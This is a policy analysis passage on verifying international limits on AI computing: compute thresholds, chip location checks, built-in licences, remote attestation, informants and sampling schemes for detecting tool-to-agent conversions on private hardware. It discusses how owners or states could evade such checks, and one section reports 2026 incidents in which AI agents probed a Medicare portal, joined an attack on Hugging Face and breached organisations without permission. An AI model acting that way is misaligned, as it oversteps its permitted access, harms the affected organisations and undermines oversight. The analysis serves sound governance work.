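| Fine-tune a model with 72 billion weights on 5,016 records | 15 H100s; 1,152 GB | No | 1.7 × 10²⁰ per pass |
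| Fine-tune a model with 355 billion weights on 78 records | 71 H100s; 5,680 GB | Yes | At most 7 × 10¹⁸ per pass |
| Reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion weights | 64 H100s | Yes, though fewer chips could do it more slowly | About 3 × 10²¹ |
| Train a new model | 10,000 H100s | Yes | 4.2–5.8 × 10²⁴ |

Only training a new model exceeds the limits on computation. The others all stay below 10²² operations, the level at which monitoring begins. The memory limit is more effective against full fine-tuning, which takes about 16 bytes per weight, so an unregistered cluster with 1,280 GB could fine-tune a model of at most 80 billion weights. Running a model takes much less memory. At four bits per weight, the same cluster could hold a model with 2.5 trillion weights, which is enough for every open-weight model described earlier except Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion. It could instead hold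 85 copies of a 15 GB model of the kind that runs on a laptop.

The agreement aims to prevent more capable models and lets people go on using existing AI, so this is not a fault in it. But a rule against agents would miss the quickest conversions if it used the same threshold. A threshold low enough to include them would cover a single gaming card, which the people who proposed these schemes do not want. Shavit calls the surveillance of personal computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor such computers at all, and also consider it morally undesirable.

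Even for large clusters, Scher and colleagues also worry that a country that abandoned the agreement might build a superintelligence before others could intervene, because the agreement lets existing chips keep working. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Cochran's proposed ban on plutonium stocks rests on the same reasoning. Scher and colleagues decided against dismantling the chips because they wanted to preserve the uses of present-day AI, so they rely on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement.

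### How soon governments could check data centres

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They base this on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that states will want to verify even military and intelligence uses of AI.

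Their optimism depends largely on devices placed outside the chips, such as monitors on network cables. They think engineers could design, build and install these in as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside chips would take years to reach enough of the world's stock. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one such device would take less than two years to design and test, though they say most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. Baker and colleagues warn that until that research progresses substantially, a determined state could probably get around both the chip features and the external devices.

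These reports agree partly because the same people worked on them. Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage both co-wrote the Oxford report, and Brundage is also one of Baker's co-authors. None of the central devices has yet been tested against a hostile government, so the estimates are closer to engineering forecasts than to the IAEA's record of inspections. The estimates apply to data centres, but Harack and colleagues note that the best gaming cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement might have to regulate those cards too or limit what they can do.

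### What the inspectors would learn

A technically sound check may still reveal too much for a state to accept. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

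Daley expects the same conflict to arise over AI and to escalate. An inspector who checks whether a training run stayed below a limit may also learn how quickly a country can assemble chips and which sites do military work, so the country restricts the data it provides. Its rival then has more doubt about its compliance and demands more access, which makes the country more afraid of spying. Better analysis does not necessarily help, because the software that detects a banned run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data.

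The neutral data centre is the main proposal for protecting secrets during inspections, since inspectors would receive a verdict and never see the weights or the code. Daley calls the general requirement "filterability", meaning that the system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and the inspected state should be able to check what others collected and kept. But he considers it conjecture that this would work against a hostile government. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six limited tasks, which is far from a whole inspection system.

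Even a perfect filter would not hide when results are reported. Daley points out that a series of simple compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and frequent reports reveal more than occasional ones. Harack and colleagues say states may want verification to lag behind the activity to ease their security concerns. Protecting secrets therefore tends to slow detection. The IAEA faces a milder version of this problem at centrifuge plants, because its inspectors are looking for uranium and can ignore most of what the plant's computers hold.

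### Borrowing the IAEA's own tools

Some critics, including Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the nuclear model altogether. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, writes that such objections usually cite broad differences in the technology, in how governments could enforce the rules and in the role of states. She responds by asking which of the agency's tools would transfer to AI, setting aside whether AI needs its own IAEA.

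She examined 24 of them. For each, she looked for an equivalent that could monitor model development or the use of computing hardware, and judged whether it was feasible technically, institutionally, politically and within a short time. She discusses three in detail.

| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of news, research papers and other public information | A public database on AI models and hardware | High: researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
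| Voluntary reports from states | Extra disclosures by AI companies, such as their use of computing power and known misuse | Medium: companies already publish some of this, but have to agree to more |
| Physical inventory listing | A confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low: no central body exists that could demand it |

The inventory listing matters most for a significant quantity, because the IAEA's material balance starts from it. Krawec gives it a low rating because the institution it needs does not exist, not because hardware is hard to count. A treaty could create that institution, much as the NPT obliged states to accept the IAEA's inspectors, but it could not change how model weights differ from plutonium. The critics are right that even a complete list of a data centre's hardware would not show whether somebody had copied a model or turned it into an agent.

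Krawec's reply works better for tools that gather information than for those that measure material. The IAEA's database collects new items twice a day, and a similar one for AI could show within a day or so that somebody had published a converted model. But by then anyone who wanted the model could have downloaded it.

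## Detecting conversion on private hardware

The quickest conversions happen on machines that none of these schemes covers, such as a gaming computer or a firm's two or three servers. The closest case that Harack and colleagues assess is a rule on AI inside weapons, and weapons, like these machines, can be small and easy to move. They expect that such a rule could be verified only to a limited degree, even after five years of serious work. That rating is partly due to military secrecy, which would not be an obstacle with a home computer, though the owner's right to privacy could be.

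A regulator would have to rely on indirect signs. The table gives rough judgements of how well seven of them would detect the conversion of a single private machine.

| Signal | What it could show | Likely delay | False alarms | Cost to privacy | In use in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power use and imagery | Large data centres | Months for a new building; under an hour for a smart meter | Very many for single machines | High if it covers homes | Yes, for large sites |
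| Chip registers and location checks | Where a chip is | Seconds to a day | Some, from slow networks | Moderate | Partly, for data-centre chips |
| Licences built into chips | Whether a chip has permission to run | One licence period or more | Few, but each could stop a lawful machine | Depends on what the chip reports | No |
| Remote proof of software | Whether a machine runs approved software | Seconds to a day | Many on ordinary computers | High | Yes, on recent data-centre chips |
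| Traces on websites and networks | What an agent does after conversion | Minutes to months | Many | High if it covers all traffic | Yes, in site owners' own logs |
| Informants | What colleagues or relatives know | Weeks to years | Some | Moderate to high | Not for this purpose |
| Watching publications | Released models and agent software | Hours to a day | Many | Low | Informally |

### Power use and location

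An Nvidia RTX 5090, the gaming card in the earlier examples, draws up to about 575 watts, much less than an electric kettle. Two servers, each with eight H100s, together draw about 20 kilowatts, as much as three electric cars charging at home. A satellite would not pick out either. An electricity meter that reports every half hour would show that a computer was busy, but the card can draw as much power in a video game as it does running a model, so almost every alarm would be false. The readings would also reveal when people get up, go out and go on holiday. Scher and Thiergart think that even inside a data centre, it would be hard to tell jobs apart by power use if the owner were a government with something to hide. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings.

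Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a location check uses the speed of light. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after *t* milliseconds puts the chip within 100*t* km of the server. If a server in Singapore receives a reply in six milliseconds from a chip that should be in Malaysia, the chip is within 600 km and cannot be in China.

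*AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* points out that a busy network slows the reply and makes the chip look further away than it is. Repeating the check helps, because only the fastest reply counts. If congestion delays one reply in five at random, the chance of it delaying all of ten replies is about one in ten million. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls the method nearly real-time for chips in use, but says it reveals little while chips are being shipped or stored. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining it with a small number of physical inspections. Researchers are still working on how a chip should prove its identity. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel recognised individual chips by their physical quirks instead of a stored key, with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

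By early December 2026 the United States was close to requiring checks of this kind on exported chips. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The Act still needed the final votes. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. It would not cover chips sold and used inside the United States. The mechanism could be a location signal or "periodic" audits. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that owners could prepare for audits on known dates, as states can for fixed inspections.

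Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that could meet part of this requirement. Its industry association called chip tracking untested and "potentially infeasible" in March, but Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, said Nvidia staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that firms outside the United States that rent out its chips must install the software. At the time, Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 processors, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, though TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has announced no penalties.

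Fleet Intelligence works only on data-centre chips. Even if it covered gaming cards, it would not detect a conversion, because the chip stays in the same place. A register could give inspectors a list of machines to sample, but the list would be incomplete from the start. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

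### Licences built into chips

A chip with a renewable licence would stop working unless the regulator kept authorising it. No such system exists for AI chips, and the Chip Security Act would not create one. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, quotes a clause under which the Act may not be read as requiring anything that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 which, according to Infobae, would require owners to have licences to run advanced processors and each processor to verify its licence before connecting.

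A licence period acts like the interval between inspections, because renewal is when the regulator gets to look. Suppose a licence lasts *L* days and each renewal has a probability *p* of revealing a conversion. An owner who converts a tool just after a renewal goes undetected for *L*/*p* days on average, the same result as for periodic visits. If she converts it at a random moment, the next renewal is on average only half a period away, so the delay falls to

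*L*/*p* − *L*/2.

The table uses a 90% chance of detection at each renewal.

| Licence period | Average delay if she converts just after renewal | Average delay if she converts at a random time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 33 days | 18 days |
| 7 days | 8 days | 4 days |
| 1 day | 27 hours | 15 hours |
| 1 hour | 67 minutes | 37 minutes |

Connecting a model to a scaffold that the owner has already tested takes minutes, so even hourly renewal would usually come too late. Renewal every few minutes would require a permanent connection to the regulator, and technical faults would stop lawful machines more often. Even if 10 million machines renewed only once a day, a technical failure in one renewal in 1,000 would stop 10,000 lawful machines every day.

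Licences do have one advantage over inspections, which is a faster response after detection. When an inspector reports missing plutonium, governments still have to agree on what to do, and the plutonium remains usable in the meantime. A regulator who detects a converted machine can refuse to renew its licence, and the chip stops working when the current licence expires. With a daily licence, that would take at most a day.

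But all of this depends on the renewal revealing something about the software. If the chip reports only its identity, *p* is zero and the owner can renew indefinitely.

A licence could instead cover a set number of operations, after which the chip would need a new licence. The count would measure how much the chip had computed but not for what purpose. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. Suppose a lawyer uses a model with 27 billion weights to summarise 20 reports of 50,000 tokens each. That is one million tokens, or about 5.4 × 10¹⁶ operations. If her neighbour runs the same model as an agent that plans a holiday in 100 steps and handles 10,000 tokens at each step, it uses the same number of tokens and operations.

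Fine-tuning would not stand out either. One pass through the 78 example tasks that Xiao and colleagues used, about 3.3 million tokens, would take 5.4 × 10¹⁷ operations on this model, as many as ten days of the lawyer's summaries. A computing allowance big enough for her monthly work would cover three such passes.

An operations limit could still restrict how many agents an owner runs at once. Harack and colleagues also list licences for particular models as a possible mechanism. Such a licence could be used to detect fine-tuning, which produces a different weights file, but would not reveal a scaffold, which leaves the file unchanged.

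### Remote proof of software

Some chips can prove remotely that nobody has altered them. In Nvidia's version, the chip measures its own configuration while running and signs the result with a certificate stored on the device. A server then compares the result with the expected values. Fleet Intelligence runs this check daily or on request, but only for the two latest generations of data-centre chips. It also collects data on temperature, power use and faults. These measurements show the machine's condition but not the purpose of the job it is running.

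A more ambitious method, confidential computing, lets an owner run an agreed program on private data and prove the result without revealing the data. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined inspected one another's code and then ran it on data that each wanted to keep private. Harack considers the method good enough for commercial AI but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. Most private owners are much weaker opponents, but the method needs their cooperation and recent data-centre hardware.

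The main difficulty on a private machine is deciding what the software should look like. A model often runs as a background service, which is the same program whether its messages come from a person typing in a chat window or from a scaffold. To tell these two uses apart, the regulator would need proof of everything on the machine and on any other computer that uses it. People constantly install games, update drivers and write small programs on their home computers, so checking against a list of approved software would produce many false alarms. It would also give the regulator a record of what everybody had installed.

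### Traces, tips and publications

An agent that acts online leaves records on the websites it visits. Many sites already look for automated visitors, which may be recognizable by their speed or the order in which they open pages. However, most automated visits are lawful, such as those by search engines and price-comparison services, so a site owner would have to distinguish a banned agent from a permitted script. Internet providers see traffic from far more machines, but encryption hides most of the content, and removing it would expose everyone's private messages. An agent that only rearranges files on its owner's computer leaves no outside record.

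Outsiders can sometimes see the hardware itself. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the security firm Lava found more than 12,000 Nvidia processors whose operators had left a monitoring tool open to the internet. About 4,700 had internet addresses in China, including 1,156 gaming cards. Lava could see each processor's model and how busy it was, and nearly 60% were idle. The firm warned that an internet address does not prove where a machine is. High usage also does not show that a processor is running an agent.

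Informants can report things that no instrument measures. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple to set up but say their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they are. If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

1 − 0.98^*n*.

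If each staff member independently has a 2% chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one does is 87% with 100 staff and 8% with four. MIRI relies on this effect to expose secret training on scattered hardware, because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites. An owner who converts a model alone at home may have told nobody who could report it.

*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill, passed by the US Senate, that would reward people for reporting illegal chip exports. Informants could receive 10 to 30% of the resulting fines, and a credible report would have to lead to an investigation within 60 days. That is far too slow to catch a tool-to-agent conversion. A reward based on fines would attract few reports about a single gaming computer unless the fines were very large. Paying people to report what relatives or flatmates do on their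 computers would also encourage malicious reports and damage trust at home.

The public AI database that Krawec describes would be the least intrusive of the seven, because it would monitor only public websites. Somebody would have to sort banned releases from the many ordinary ones, and the database would not reveal private conversions. But the regulator would learn from it when a new release had shortened the conversion time for everybody else.

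Published weights may also contain evidence about their origin. Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* describes work by the researcher Will Depue, who found that traces of a model's random starting values can survive training and indicate which kind of chip generated them. He exactly reproduced 445 rows of one Chinese model's starting weights on an Nvidia B300, but could not do so on the older H100. His method also identified the correct kind of chip for all 24 models whose developers had already named their hardware. This resembles swabbing an enrichment plant for particles, but it works only after somebody has published the weights. If an owner had only fine-tuned an existing model, it would presumably still carry traces of the original developer's chips, not the owner's.

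### A sample of ten million machines

None of these signals can find most conversions without a closer look at the machine. Suppose, purely hypothetically, that a country has 10 million private machines able to run a useful agent, that inspectors have a complete list of them, and that an inspector who checks a converted machine always recognises it. The sampling rule for sealed cans then gives the number of random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If owners have converted 1,000 machines, it is

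*n* = 10,000,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) ≈ 29,900.

If only one owner has converted a machine, inspectors need to check 9.5 million.

The checks also have to finish within the conversion time, or the inspectors will find agents that are already running. Because inspectors do not know when a conversion will begin, they have to repeat the whole sample in every period of that length. The table shows how many inspectors that would take if each made 1,000 checks a year, the rate Shavit assumed for data-centre chips.

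| Machines converted | Checks in each round | Inspectors for monthly rounds | Inspectors for weekly rounds | Inspectors for daily rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29,900 | 360 | 1,600 | 10,900 |
| 100 | 295,000 | 3,500 | 15,300 | 108,000 |
| 10 | 2.6 million | 31,100 | 135,000 | 945,000 |
| 1 | 9.5 million | 114,000 | 494,000 | 3.5 million |

Monthly rounds against 1,000 conversions would take 360 inspectors, not many more than the IAEA's 280. The IAEA uses a one-month interval for plutonium, but a prepared owner can fine-tune a model within a day, which would require daily rounds and 10,900 inspectors. A ten-minute conversion would require about 1.6 million inspectors, and it would also have to produce something they could observe in that time.

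Inspectors would learn less from finding one converted machine than from finding one empty can in a plutonium store. A single operator controls the store, so one empty can shows that the state has broken its agreement. The 1,000 converted machines might have 1,000 owners. A round of 29,900 checks would find three of them on average and leave 997 running. To find 95% of them, inspectors would have to check 95% of all machines. Finding one would be much more useful if a single group had converted them all. MIRI expects that inspecting one site in a secret training network might produce evidence that leads to the rest.

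Remote software could cheaply make 29,900 checks a day, but it would make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1% of lawful machines, each round would produce about 300 false alarms and three real ones. Reducing the error rate to 0.01% would cut the false alarms to about three. An inspector would still have to examine each flagged machine before anyone could act, and the conversion might be over by then.

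### How long detection took in 2026

In several cases in 2026, AI agents reached systems they had no permission to use. The agents' developers had far better evidence than an inspector of private hardware would have, because the agents ran on computers that the developers or their test partners controlled, and the developers had logs to examine. The table shows what the agents did, when somebody noticed, and when the public found out.

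| Incident | Act | Detection | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent and a Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI learned of it in August | September |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face, no later than 16 July; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | 16 July |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April | No later than 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | No later than 25 September | By 25 September |

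OpenAI took between six and eleven weeks to find out about the Medicare case. The Associated Press reported that the company disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government sites.

The Hugging Face attack came to light faster, partly because the victim had its own security staff. Hugging Face announced the break-in three days after it ended, before anyone had publicly identified the attacker. OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's review in August found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. This large record existed during the attack but, like camera footage from a nuclear store, could help only once somebody examined it.

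Anthropic's cases took longer to reach the public. According to Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April, so the earliest breach was at least three months old. OpenAI, which by September had a recent reason to watch closely, took no more than five days to detect and disclose that month's case, and stopped the training run.

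These few cases include only acts that somebody eventually noticed, so the average delay for all such acts may be longer. They also show how long people took to detect unauthorised behaviour by systems that were already agents, not how long it would take to detect a conversion. If a converted machine behaved lawfully, there would be no victim to report it. On private hardware, the person best placed to read the logs would be the owner who had carried out the conversion.

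### Preventing conversion beforehand

If detection can't be quick enough, a regulator could try to make conversion harder, as Cochran proposed for nuclear weapons. One way is to stop developers from publishing the weights of new models. As with a Scientist AI whose weights stay private, users could not fine-tune the model, and the company running it could watch for requests typical of an agent. Detection would then happen at a few companies instead of on millions of private machines, but those companies would see more of what their users do.

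It would not affect open-weight models already downloaded. These would gradually fall behind the best closed models, but their owners could keep improving them with new scaffolds and examples. A single leak would also undo much of the benefit. If ten companies each had an independent 3% chance of losing a model's weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

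Governments could also change the hardware. Scher and Thiergart want early work on chips that can run models but not train them. They also suggest limiting how fast groups of, for example, 128 chips can exchange data with the outside, which would leave enough capacity to send text but not to train a large model across many sites. Chips that could not train would prevent fine-tuning but not the fastest conversion, because a scaffold only needs a chip that can run the model.

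New hardware rules would take years to have much effect. Under the March text that Rehman quotes, the Commerce Department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms for exported chips and could take two more to require them. If the Act became law in December 2026, the requirement might not begin until the end of 2030. Even if the requirement then covered every new machine and owners replaced a fifth of the older ones each year, about half of the machines in use would still lack the mechanism in early 2034.

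A ban on training permitted tools on agent behaviour would be less burdensome. It would lengthen the conversion from minutes to perhaps a day, giving hourly licences or daily checks some chance of working. Scher and Thiergart mention a related idea, designing AI systems to refuse to violate agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but possibly very difficult for more capable ones.

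### Whether only large-scale agents matter

Many proposals deliberately exclude private machines. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to large-scale computing to avoid intruding on smaller activities. MIRI chose its limits so that ordinary people would never break them by accident. On this view, a regulator can ignore an agent that books holidays, because the worst harms need a very capable model or very many copies, and either would need hardware that is hard to hide.

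The argument is strongest for training, which needs many chips and fast connections between them. Running agents needs much less of both. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would have needed 700 gaming cards at one agent per card, but a server chip can handle dozens of conversations at once. MIRI's proposal would let an owner keep up to 16 H100s unregistered, and running 700 agents on those would mean about 44 per chip. That is feasible with a small model, though it would be much weaker than the one OpenAI was testing.

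How long that difference offers protection depends on how quickly small models improve. If the lag that Somala and Emberson estimated continues, models that run on gaming cards will match the abilities of the best July 2026 models during 2027. A threshold measured in chips would then cover less of the danger each year, unless defences improved as quickly or regulators lowered the threshold towards the level of home computers.

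Police could investigate small-scale misuse after the harm occurs, as they do with most crimes. Nobody inspects every home printer for forged banknotes, because a forged note does limited damage and the police can trace it later. The same approach would work for an AI agent that runs on one computer and commits fraud, if its victims can recover and investigators can find the owner. It would fail if a single machine could cause irreversible harm.
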